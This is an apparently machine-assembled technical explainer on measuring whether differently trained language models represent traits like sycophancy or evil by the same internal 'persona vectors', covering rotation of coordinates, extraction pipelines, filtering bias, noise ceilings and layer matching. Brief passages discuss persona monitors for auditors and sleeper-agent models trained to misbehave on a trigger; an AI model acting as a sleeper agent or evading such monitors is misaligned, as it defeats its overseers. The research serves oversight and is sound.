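# Measuring similarity of persona representations across differently trained language models

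## What a persona vector is and why two models' vectors cannot be compared directly

A persona vector is a direction in a large language model's internal activations that is associated with a character trait, such as sycophancy, politeness or humour. Researchers compute one by averaging the model's activations over responses that show the trait and over responses that do not, then subtracting the second average from the first. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) introduced the name and demonstrated the method on the open models Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly for evil, sycophancy and the tendency to make up facts.

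Each model has its own vector for a trait such as sycophancy, and two models that differ in architecture, data or training may not represent the trait in the same way. An auditor needs to know whether they do before trusting a persona monitor built on one model to work on another. Researchers need to know this too before assuming that a finding about personas in one model, often a small open one, holds for any other.

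### Layers, the residual stream and trait directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, this list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the list and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running total, called the residual stream, as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, a matrix turns the total into a score for every possible next token.

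At a given layer and token, the residual stream is a vector h of d numbers, where d is the model's width. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, worked with models of three widths: d is 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, 3,584 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 5,120 for both Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B.

The persona vector lives in this space. In the notation of Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, it is a difference of two means at a chosen layer:

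v = (1/|S⁺|) Σ aᵢ − (1/|S⁻|) Σ aⱼ

Here S⁺ is the set of responses that show the trait, S⁻ is the set of responses that suppress it, and each a is the residual stream averaged over the tokens of one response. Anything the two sets share, such as the topic or the language, cancels in the subtraction. Getting sets that differ in little besides the trait takes a pipeline of prompts and filters, which the next section describes.

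One of the vector's two uses is steering, which adds a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model generates, h ← h + αv. In Lambert's description, steering with an "evil" vector at α = 0.5 makes the model's advice slightly less ethical but leaves it largely helpful, while α = 2.5 makes it produce extreme and harmful content. A negative α suppresses the trait.

Probing reads a model's activations without changing them. The dot product of h with v measures how far the current activation lies along the trait direction, and Anthropic found that its value before the response begins predicts how strongly the response will show the trait. A probe can also use a vector other than a difference of means. Tsatsos, for instance, uses the weight vector of a logistic regression fitted to the activations.

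Researchers mostly compare two directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In spaces this large, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Their cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, which *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) puts at 0.016 to 0.020 for widths between 2,560 and 4,096. So a cosine of 0.3 is at least 15 standard deviations above the mean for random directions, although it would look like a weak relation in most fields.

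Cosine similarity works well within one model because both vectors use the same coordinates, so the cosine measures a real angle between them. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a cosine of +0.751 between the vectors for "calm" and "dependable", and −0.714 between "calm" and "careless". Lambert, summarising the same work, calls vectors from different personality dimensions roughly independent, which is hard to reconcile with those two numbers. What such figures reveal about the model's training text is debatable.

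### The coordinate problem

Two unrelated models do not meet that condition. If their widths differ, the cosine is undefined, because the dot product multiplies the numbers in matching positions of the two vectors, and the longer vector has positions the shorter one lacks. If their widths are equal, the cosine can be calculated, but the result has nothing to do with the trait.

The reason is that nothing in a transformer's design fixes which coordinates the residual stream uses. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues pointed out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, and leave the model's behaviour as it was. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved this on the way to a method for compressing models. Their construction takes any orthogonal matrix Q, meaning a rotation, possibly with a reflection, that preserves all lengths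 and angles:

1. Multiply the embedding matrix by Q, so that every vector enters the stream rotated.
2. Multiply the matrix through which each layer reads the stream by the inverse of Q. The layer then works on exactly the numbers it had before.
3. Multiply each layer's output matrix by Q, so that its result joins the stream rotated like everything else.
4. Apply the inverse of Q once more before the final scores.

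The only remaining operation on the stream is normalisation, which divides a vector by its length, and a rotation does not change lengths. The new model therefore gives the same output as the original for every input, although almost every vector inside it is different. LayerNorm is an exception because it is a kind of normalisation that also subtracts the average of the coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, this subtraction singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid the problem by folding the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices before rotating.

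The argument also holds despite the rounding errors of real hardware. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied random rotations to a trained 200-million-parameter model that omits the mean subtraction. The rotations changed the loss by far less than retraining with a different random seed does.

In a two-dimensional toy example, model B is model A with its residual stream rotated by 90 degrees, so every activation (x, y) in A becomes (−y, x) in B. The final matrix scores one flattering word by taking the dot product of the activation with a weight vector.

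| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation with sycophancy | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Mean activation without it | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Persona vector | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Weights for the flattering word | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Word's score at the sycophantic mean | 7 | 7 |
| Score after adding the model's own persona vector | 9 | 9 |

The persona vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, although the two models are identical in every other respect. The cosine here reflects only the angle of the rotation. A rotation by 180 degrees would have given −1, which would wrongly suggest that B represents sycophancy as the opposite of what A does. Steering B with A's vector also fails. Adding A's vector (1, 0) to B's activation (−1, 3) gives (0, 3), which lowers the flattering word's score from 7 to 6 instead of raising it to 9.

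All angles between vectors within a model stay the same. If politeness is (0.6, 0.8) in A, it is (−0.8, 0.6) in B, and its cosine with sycophancy is 0.6 in both.

Two models with different widths can also represent a trait in the same way. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends the rotation argument to rectangular matrices, which widen a model without changing what it computes. For example, Model A could be rewritten in three dimensions with (0, 1, 0) as its persona vector. Padding the old vector (1, 0) with a zero gives (1, 0, 0), whose cosine with the new vector is again 0.

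Two models could therefore use unrelated coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested whether trained models do, using nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small research model of width 512, that differed in their random seeds. For each pair, McCann fitted the rotation that best mapped one model's activations onto the other's. Statistically, these rotations looked like draws from the uniform distribution over all rotations, so at this size a new seed was enough to make the coordinates unrelated. The result does not establish that much larger models differ only by a rotation.

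Some evidence suggests that the scrambling of coordinates between models is not quite total. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) paired one Pythia model with twelve others and matched each coordinate in one model to the best-correlated coordinate in the other. The matched coordinates correlated at 0.27 on average, against 0.25 after a random rotation, and the correlation was higher without the rotation in all twelve pairs. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspect that the cause is the Adam optimiser, the usual training algorithm, which scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. The effect looks real, but it doesn't justify comparing two models' vectors directly by cosine, because the study searched for each coordinate's best match, whereas a cosine pairs coordinate 17 with coordinate 17 whether or not they correspond.

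We should therefore expect a near-zero cosine between unrelated models whether they represent the trait identically or in completely different ways, so it is not evidence for either.

### Three meanings of "similar"

The claim that two models represent sycophancy similarly can be about geometry, causal effect or visible behaviour, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The geometric claim is that the trait direction has the same position relative to other directions in both models, or that aligning the two spaces maps one model's vector onto the other's. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) makes a comparison of this sort without directly comparing vectors from different models. It lists which roles lie close to the default assistant persona, and which lie far from it, within each of Gemma, Qwen and Llama. "Generalist" is close in all three. The most distant roles include "fool"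 and "zealot" in Gemma and Llama, but "poet" and "pirate" in Qwen.

The causal claim, that adding the direction changes the models' behaviour in the same way, can hold even when the vectors have low cosine similarity. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted persona vectors at successive points in the training of OLMo-3-7B, a model with public checkpoints. The earliest vectors they could extract had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones (an angle of more than 70 degrees), yet vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant. Vectors can also be at least this similar and have no effect. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* compared vectors meant to make the written reasoning of Qwen-3.5 9B more faithful, each extracted from a different question set. Their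 cosines with each other were 0.30 to 0.64, but they did not change the model's behaviour. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore not enough to determine whether a vector will steer a model.

The behavioural claim is only that the models' responses show the trait to the same degree. It is the easiest claim to check but provides the least evidence about the models' internals because, as McCann notes, models with identical inputs and outputs can still have entirely different internal causal pathways. Models that behave differently can also share a representation. For example, two models may have the same sycophancy direction, but one will flatter its users more if its activations usually lie further along that direction.

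### Four kinds of model pair

How much of this anyone can test depends on how the two models are related. From closest to most distant:

| Pair | What the models share | Direct cosine | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one training run | Width, and coordinates that may drift | Meaningful, less so across long gaps | All, including unchanged vectors and probes |
| Fine-tunes of one base model | Width, and coordinates inherited from the base | Meaningful | All, including unchanged vectors and probes |
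| Sizes within a family | Usually the tokeniser and much of the data and recipe | Meaningless, even at equal width | Arrangement of traits, transfer after fitting a map, behaviour |
| Different families | Little beyond the general architecture | Meaningless | As for sizes, with tokens that may not line up |

Checkpoints of a single run are the easiest case, but McCann reports that the rotation account holds between them too. The 0.3 that Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured may therefore combine a change in the persona with a drift of the coordinates. The drift cannot have been complete, because the early vectors still steered the later model without any correction.

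Fine-tunes of the same base model start from the same weights, so their coordinates are the same at first, and training changes them only to a limited extent. Tsatsos compared four base models with two successors each and found that the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees (cosines of about 0.96 to 0.82). Probes trained on the base models kept nearly all their accuracy on the successors. This similarity seems to depend on common descent. Tsatsos cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Directions that detected the misbehaviour carried over only between sleeper agents built on the same base model.

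Mistaken comparisons are most likely between models of different sizes in the same family. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B have the same developer and the same width of 5,120, so a cosine between their persona vectors is easy to compute and tempting to report. But if each model began from its own random weights, the two have less in common than McCann's nine copies of Pythia, which shared an architecture and a training set and still ended up in unrelated coordinates. If the developer instead made the smaller model by cutting down the larger one, some of the coordinates could carry over.

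When models come from different families, researchers either avoid taking cosines between their vectors or first convert one model's vector into the other's activation space. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) took the first approach in *From Stories to Features*, using vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. They computed the cosines among the vectors within each model and compared the resulting tables. The second approach converts the persona vector with an activation map, a function fitted to predict one model's activations from the other's on the same texts. Because different families usually split text into different tokens, researchers must define which positions in a text correspond before they can fit the map.

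## Extracting the same trait from each model

Comparing two models requires a persona vector from each, and these vectors depend on the extraction method as well as the model. If the method works differently on the two models, it can make identical representations look different. The method can also make different representations look alike by adding the same component to both vectors.

Anthropic's pipeline takes the name of a trait and a plain-language description of it, and automates everything after that. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built a simplified version and describe the original steps:

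1. A frontier model writes five pairs of system prompts (instructions that a model receives before the conversation begins). One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other discourages it. The frontier model also writes forty questions and a rubric for scoring the trait.
2. The model under study answers half of the questions, ten times under each prompt. This gives 1,000 rollouts that should show the trait and 1,000 that should not. The remaining questions serve to test the vector later.
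3. Another language model, the judge, scores every rollout for the trait. Rollouts whose score does not match their prompt drop out.
4. The remaining rollouts give the persona vector as the difference of means defined earlier, using response tokens only.

Researchers can use the same prompts, questions and judge for every model, but each model generates its own responses, so these still differ between models.

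### Prompts and questions

The choice of frontier model to write the prompts seems to matter little for steering. *PERSONA* steered LLaMA-3-8B with vectors based on prompts from several models, and prompts from larger models gave only slightly better scores on a personality benchmark. Vectors with similar scores may still point in different directions, so using the same set of prompts for the two models being compared is safest.

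For models whose chat format has no place for a system prompt, Kocielnik and colleagues put the text at the start of the user's message. Base models have not learned to follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave theirs a description of a character called Alex and the start of a sentence for the model to continue, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet".

They also tested how much the format matters, using the trait "evil" in OLMo-3-7B. Besides descriptions of Alex, they tried dialogue, where the model writes Alex's next line after some example conversations, and narration, where it continues a story after example stories. They extracted a vector from each format and used each vector to steer the model on test prompts in all three formats. Without steering, the model's evil score averaged 1.6 out of 100.

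| Format used for extraction | Share of responses that passed the filter | Average rise in evil score when steering |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 72% | 12.8 |
| Dialogue | 14% | 9.9 |
| Narration | 28% | 12.2 |

Each vector significantly raised the score on every format, except the dialogue vector on narration prompts, though the effect varied a lot from answer to answer. But the cosines between the three vectors were all below 0.5. The vectors also brought out different kinds of evil. The description vector produced more attacks by people with wounded pride, while the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of a moral cause and very little sadism. The cosines were also below 0.5 in Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model.

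If one model's vector comes from descriptions and another's from dialogue, a cosine of 0.45 between them is no evidence that the models represent the trait differently, because vectors extracted in these two ways from a single model have about the same cosine.

Kocielnik and colleagues found an even larger effect of method for risk-taking. They made vectors in nine ways for each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested whether each vector changed the model's answers to questionnaires and its choices in two gambling games clearly more than random vectors did. Vectors based on descriptions of people's personalities, including one from their version of Anthropic's pipeline, changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests and the choices in none of 40. Vectors based on the model's own choices in the games changed those choices in all 16 tests but had little effect on the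 questionnaires. The vectors that changed choices were nearly perpendicular to those that changed questionnaire answers. Either kind could be called "the risk-taking vector", so a comparison has to use the same kind in both models.

The questions can bring a second trait into the vector. In the simplified pipeline, Kocielnik and colleagues used twelve questions written for the Big Five, psychology's five standard personality dimensions. Three were about planning, deadlines and keeping track of tasks. Risk-seeking responses described spontaneity and cautious ones described careful preparation, so the two sets differed in conscientiousness as well as in risk. If one model writes more about planning than another, their risk vectors will differ for that reason alone. To guard against such problems when extracting vectors for 385 traits from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026),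 in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, used a judge to reject any scenario that named the trait, favoured one kind of response or mainly tested something else.

### Responses and the judge's filter

Models write different text even when given identical prompts. When Kocielnik and colleagues asked models with a "bold" prompt how they like to spend a free afternoon, Qwen2.5-7B wrote about skateboarding and Ministral-3-8B about casinos. OLMo-3-7B opened with a disclaimer that an AI has no personal experiences, under both the bold and the cautious prompts. A disclaimer that appears equally in both sets of responses cancels in the subtraction, but it takes up tokens that could have shown the trait. If it appears mostly in one set, it becomes part of the vector. Running the models on the same text avoids this, and a later section covers that control.

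The judge's filter can remove such responses, though Kocielnik and colleagues left it out. Thresholds vary between studies. *Persona Matters* (2026) kept responses that scored at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence, while Geng and colleagues required a score above 70 for one end of a trait scale and below 30 for the other. The choice of judge appears to make little difference. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the new vectors had cosines of at least 0.93 with the old ones for all four traits.

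Selection is a bigger problem, because the filter removes different responses in different models. Suppose model A will act out any character, while model B refuses most requests to be manipulative. Of 1,000 positive rollouts, perhaps 900 survive for A and 40 for B. B's 40 are a biased sample of its manipulative writing, probably drawn from questions that allowed a mild or joking answer, or from the few prompts that got past its safety training. A's vector then captures manipulation in general while B's captures the mild or joking kind, so their cosine may be low even if the two models represent manipulation identically. The filter can also hide how rarely B behaves this way, because the surviving responses all show the trait clearly, and the difference is visible only in the share of responses that passed.

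Geng and colleagues measured the shortage in Qwen. They generated 150 responses for each end of 402 trait scales and required at least ten clear examples per end. On 54 of the scales, one end was harmful. The harmful end had fewer than ten clear examples on 18 of these scales when the prompt named only the trait, as in Anthropic's method, on 5 when it named a fictional character known for the trait, and on none when it named both.

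Naming characters fixes the shortage but also changes the vectors. For 220 traits that had enough examples with every kind of prompt, Geng and colleagues compared the pattern of similarities among the model's trait vectors with the pattern in human ratings of fictional characters. The two correlated at 0.635 when prompts named only the trait and 0.775 when they also named the character. A researcher who starts naming characters because one model refuses should therefore do so for both models.

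Even with identical prompts, the responses lost to filtering differ between models. *The Assistant Axis* made separate vectors for responses that fully adopted a role and for those in which the model played the role but still identified as an AI, if at least ten such responses remained. The same 275 roles yielded between 377 and 463 vectors, depending on the model. A shared "robot" label does not justify comparing one model's "fully robot" vector with another's "somewhat robot" vector.

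Filtering can also stop the topic from cancelling out between positive and negative responses. If B's surviving positive responses all come from five questions about fiction, while its negative responses come from all twenty, the difference between them reflects fiction as well as manipulation. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) avoids this by keeping a combination of prompt and question only if both its positive and negative responses pass the filter. For two models, a stricter rule would keep only the combinations that pass in both, with equal numbers of responses from each model.

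### Which tokens to average and how to fit the direction

Averaging over the whole response makes sense if personas persist over many tokens, as Anthropic suspects. The main alternatives are averaging over the prompt and using only its last token. According to Kocielnik and colleagues, Anthropic chose response averages after testing them against prompt-based alternatives.

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, got a different ranking. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and briefly explain its answers. They gave the model these explanations as character descriptions and recorded its activations while it answered ten general questions. At each layer, they used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted the characters' trait scores, separately for activations averaged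 over the prompt, averaged over the response, and taken at the last prompt token. They also tried singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions in which activations vary most, regardless of trait scores.

In the steering test, the model picked the five statements that described it best from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. The regression vector from the prompt average was the most reliable, and steering harder with it consistently moved the choices towards extraversion. The response-average vector was less reliable, and the vectors from the last prompt token and from SVD failed. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, neither the prompt-average nor the response-average vector had any visible effect.

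One trait and ten statements in one model are too little evidence to determine which tokens are best. The result may conflict with Anthropic's choice because of the task, the model or the fitting method. A regression vector and a difference of means usually point in different directions even on the same data, because regression gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons. If the best token position depends on the model, using the same position for two models could give a good vector in one and a useless vector in the other. Their cosine similarity would be low, which could easily be mistaken for a difference in how the models represent the trait. Checking that each vector steers its own model before comparing them would help avoid this mistake. The choice of layer raises a similar problem, which the next section discusses.

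### The part that all trait vectors share

Some versions of the pipeline contrast a persona with ordinary assistant behaviour instead of with its opposite. *BILLY* (2025), for example, compares responses under persona prompts with responses under a neutral prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant." The positive responses then differ from the negative ones in the trait and also in that the model is playing a role. If c is the shift in activations that role-play causes and sₜ is the shift specific to trait t, the vector for each trait is

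vₜ = c + sₜ

Suppose c is twice as long as each sₜ and all these vectors are perpendicular to each other. The vectors for any two traits then have a cosine of 4/5 = 0.8, although the traits have nothing in common. Similarly, two models' sycophancy vectors could have a cosine of 0.8 because the models represent role-play alike, even if the parts specific to sycophancy are unrelated.

Subtracting the mean vector over all the traits removes c, where s̄ is the mean of the trait-specific parts:

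vₜ − v̄ = (c + sₜ) − (c + s̄) = sₜ − s̄

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) used this subtraction to study how a student model picks up a trait from number sequences written by a teacher model. The teacher's vectors came only from number sequences, so the researchers expected them to overlap heavily across traits. With the shared part removed, the cosine similarity between teacher and student vectors was high for the same trait and mostly near 0 for different traits.

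The subtraction also removes s̄, so the mean should cover the same traits in both models, preferably many. If T trait-specific parts are perpendicular and equally long, subtracting their mean gives every pair a cosine of −1/(T − 1). With four traits this is −0.33, which could be mistaken for real opposition between traits, but with a hundred it is only −0.01.

Another limit is that the subtraction removes only the average amount of role-play. After subtracting the mean role vector, *The Assistant Axis* found the direction along which the role vectors still varied most. At the middle layer of all three models, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the direction from the average role to the default assistant, so the roles still differed largely in how far they took the model from its usual persona. A trait that requires heavy acting, as "evil" probably does, would likewise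 keep some of the role-play component.

When both prompts ask for a character, most of c should cancel without this extra step. Geng and colleagues used role-play at both ends of each scale, and the mean of their 385 vectors was only 6.8% as long as a typical single vector. This is weak evidence that c cancelled, because the choice of which end counts as positive was arbitrary. A component that runs from villains to heroes, for instance, would point one way for some traits and the opposite way for others, so it would cancel out in the mean.

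Removing everything that trait vectors share removes too much. When *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) made its Big Five vectors strictly perpendicular to one another, steering became much weaker.

### Reliability and the noise ceiling

Two extractions from the same model do not give exactly the same vector, because each uses a limited number of random rollouts. The reliability of a persona vector is the cosine between two independent extractions of equal size. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) estimated a direction for each of two kinds of error in the models' risk classifications. It compared the cosine between these directions with a reliability value, the cosine between two estimates of the same direction from separate halves of the patients, instead of with 1.

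The effect of noise is easy to derive if both models' vectors are in a common space, either because the models share a base or because an activation map has converted one of them. Each measured vector x is then the true vector v plus noise e:

x₁ = v₁ + e₁ and x₂ = v₂ + e₂

Independent noise has an average dot product of zero with the true vectors and with any other noise. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the actual dot products are usually small enough to ignore.

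1. The noise therefore drops out of the dot product between the models: x₁·x₂ ≈ v₁·v₂.
2. It still makes each vector longer: |x₁|² ≈ |v₁|² + |e₁|².
3. A second extraction from model 1 has the same true vector and fresh noise of the same size. Its cosine with the first is r₁ ≈ |v₁|² / (|v₁|² + |e₁|²), so |x₁| ≈ |v₁|/√r₁. The same holds for model 2.
4. Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives: measured cosine = true cosine × √(r₁·r₂).

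The factor √(r₁·r₂) is the noise ceiling, the cosine you would measure between two models with identical trait directions. Psychologists have long used the same formula for correlations between imperfect tests, and *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies it to the agreement between neural networks and human raters. With reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.81, the ceiling is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A measured cosine of 0.54 then implies a true cosine of about 0.54/0.72 = 0.75.

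Low reliabilities make the corrected value unstable. If both are 0.2, an error of 0.05 in the measured cosine becomes 0.25 after the correction. More data makes the vectors more reliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors from small samples with a reference vector from 500 pairs of activations on 36 datasets. With 100 pairs, most had a cosine above 0.9 with the reference. These cosines overstate reliability because the samples came from the same 500 pairs and the reference had less noise. Under the model above, a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a reliability of about 0.76.

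Researchers can split one set of rollouts into halves and compare the two vectors instead of running the pipeline twice. Each half's vector has twice the noise variance of the full-set vector, so the cosine h between the halves underestimates the full set's reliability. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2h/(1 + h), corrects for this, so a cosine of 0.47 gives a reliability of 0.64. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes the usual practice of averaging over many random splits.

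All of this assumes independent noise. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) states that, for a similar correction, the errors must be uncorrelated with the true values and with each other. If two extractions from one model use the same questions, the peculiarities of those questions affect both, which makes the reliability too high and the corrected cosine too low. If two different models answer the same questions, these peculiarities can instead raise the cosine between the models.

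Using the same source material for two traits can make their directions look much more similar than they are. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) extracted emotion directions from a speech model using recordings of ten speakers. Roughly a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from using the same voices for both. When the directions being compared came from different speakers, "angry" had a cosine similarity of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with "surprise", so the direction was barely specific to anger.

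The reliability of a persona vector likewise depends on what changes between the two extractions:

| What changed within one model | Similarity of the two vectors | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 0.93 or higher | Moskvoretskii and colleagues |
| The characters in the prompts | 0.595 (median) | Geng and colleagues |
| The format of the prompts | Below 0.5 | Moskvoretskii and colleagues |

Geng and colleagues report a correlation, which is almost identical to the cosine for their vectors. It is below 1 partly because each character had few responses. The median for different traits was 0.003, so the vectors were still clearly specific to their traits.

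If only the rollouts change between extractions, the ceiling suits a claim about whether two models agree on these particular prompts. A claim about sycophancy in general also needs fresh prompts and questions, which will usually lower the ceiling. No choice of split corrects an error that recurs in every extraction. If a model's refusals leave only mild examples of a trait, a second extraction will have the same bias, so the reliability can be high even when the corrected cosine is wrong.

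## Matching layers, token positions and activation scales

A model has a different persona vector for the same trait at every layer, and the vector also depends on which tokens the activations come from. Comparing two models therefore requires matching their layers and token positions. Steering comparisons also require equally strong steering in both models, even though activation norms can be thousands of times larger in one model than in another. A poor match in layer, token position or steering strength can look like a difference in how the models represent the trait.

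A layer mismatch can even make a model look different from itself. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the early layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to tell whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. On the late layers of the same model, the probe was wrong in 86% of test cases, far worse than guessing. If the two sets of activations had come from two models, a researcher could easily have concluded that one model encodes the distinction backwards.

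### Where a trait is readable and where it acts

A trait is readable at a layer if a probe can detect it there, and the layer is effective for steering if adding the trait's vector there changes the model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured both at ten depths in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, for concepts including truthfulness. The reading score below is the probability that the best probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. The steering effect is how much adding the mean-difference vector raised the log-likelihood of the correct answer relative to the most likely wrong one.

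| Relative depth | Reading score (Llama / Qwen / Gemma) | Steering effect (Llama / Qwen / Gemma) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.946 / 0.932 / 0.927 | 0.455 / 0.269 / 0.246 |
| 0.44 | 0.960 / 0.961 / 0.968 | 0.333 / 0.600 / 0.561 |
| 0.56 | 0.952 / 0.965 / 0.964 | 0.117 / 0.289 / 0.046 |
| 0.88 | 0.937 / 0.945 / 0.949 | 0.011 / 0.136 / 0.033 |

Truthfulness stays readable almost to the top layer of each network, but steering stops working at a much earlier layer. The models also differ in where steering works best. Of the three models, Llama appears to respond most strongly to the truthfulness vector at a relative depth of 0.31 and least strongly at 0.44. Testing only the first depth would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion about Llama from testing only the second.

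The pattern also depends on the concept. For sentiment, the steering effect stayed high in Llama's upper layers and was still rising in Qwen at the deepest layer tested.

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, found gaps of 7, 10 and 9 layers between the best layers for reading and for steering emotions in three models that accept text, audio and images. The best steering layer was earlier than the best reading layer in two models and later in MiniCPM-o-4.5. They conclude that the best steering layer stays in a narrow band across architectures, at relative depths of 0.48 to 0.74. Three models are weak evidence for a general rule, because three depths picked at random would fall within a band this narrow about one time in six. MiniCPM also barely responded when they steered four of its layers at once, so its best steering layer may be partly noise.

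The gap between the best layer for reading an attribute and the best layer for steering it can also be small. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), a study of speech models, reports best reading and steering layers of 13 and 12 for age in HuBERT, but 9 and 23 for speaker gender in Whisper.

For personality traits, a single exploratory forum post reports a gap of about six layers between where probes detect a trait best and where the trait depends most on the network. In a 28-layer chat model, probes detected sycophancy best at layer 21, and agreeableness and risk-seeking at layer 20. The author then damaged parts of the network one at a time, using a matched science test as a control. Relative to the control, sycophancy suffered most from losing attention blocks in layers 12 to 16 and feed-forward blocks in layers 14 and 18. The layer 18 block mattered most, and it is only three layers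 before the layer where probes detected sycophancy best. Damaging a layer never hurt agreeableness or risk-seeking more than it hurt the control. The six-layer figure therefore rests on one trait in one model, with one random seed and about 150 two-choice questions per score. The experiment also tested which parts of the network the trait depends on, and adding a vector may work best elsewhere.

### Rules for choosing layers

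The simplest way to match layers is by relative depth, which pairs layer 14 of 32 with layer 21 of 48. The main evidence for this rule is *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025). They ran 2,048 web texts through 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and found each text's ten nearest neighbours at every layer. For every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths agreed on the neighbours more than other layers did.

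But the match is only approximate. For one text, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten neighbours, while layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none. Equal relative depth would have paired Llama's layer 10 with Gemma's layer 13, however, since Llama has 32 layers and Gemma has 42. Wolfram and Schein describe the sequence of representations as stretched and squeezed to fit each architecture. Wang and colleagues also used relative depth to transfer their choice of steering layers from Qwen to the other two models. Steering towards joy worked in Phi-4 but had almost no effect in MiniCPM.

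Another rule uses the layer where steering works best in each model. This suits causal claims, since it avoids testing a vector where it is unlikely to work. But the best layer can differ between traits, and cosines between a model's trait vectors are meaningful only if all the vectors come from the same layer. Single-layer steering can also fail for reasons unrelated to the trait. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering one layer disappeared within a few layers and left the model's behaviour unchanged, while the effect of steering a range of layers reached the output. Both models should therefore be steered at the same number of layers, or at a similar share of their layers.

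Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, matched layers by the similarity of their activations. They fixed a layer in the smaller model and picked the layer in the larger one with the highest average SVCCA correlation, a measure of how well the main directions of variation in two sets of activations line up. Their choices were close to equal relative depth but not identical:

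| Fixed layer | Layer chosen by SVCCA | Layer at equal relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, 3 of 6 | Pythia-160m, 4 of 12 | 6 |
| GPT-2 small, 6 of 12 | GPT-2 medium, 10 of 24 | 12 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 20 of 26 | Gemma-2-9B, 33 of 42 | 32 |

The rule adapts to stretching and needs no trait data, so it can't favour layers where the trait vectors happen to agree. However, most of the variation in ordinary text is unrelated to sycophancy, so the layers that match best overall may not match best for the trait.

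The last option is to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other. The resulting grid helps distinguish a shift in depth from a real difference in how the models represent the trait. High similarities should form a band off the diagonal if the models represent the trait alike but at different depths, and no band should appear if they represent it differently. Computing the same grid within a single model shows how quickly similarity falls when layers are mismatched by two, four or eight steps.

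A sensible default is to choose the layers by relative depth or SVCCA before looking at the trait results, then publish the grid so readers can see how much the choice matters.

### Why the best cell of a grid is misleading

Many studies compute the similarity for every pair of layers and report the highest value. This makes even unrelated models look similar, because the highest of many chance values is usually well above zero. Suppose the similarity for each pair varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of 100 independent values would average about 0.25, and the highest of 1,000 about 0.32. Two models with 32 and 48 layers have 1,536 layer pairs. Neighbouring layers are alike, so the effective number is smaller, but the highest value is still biased upward.

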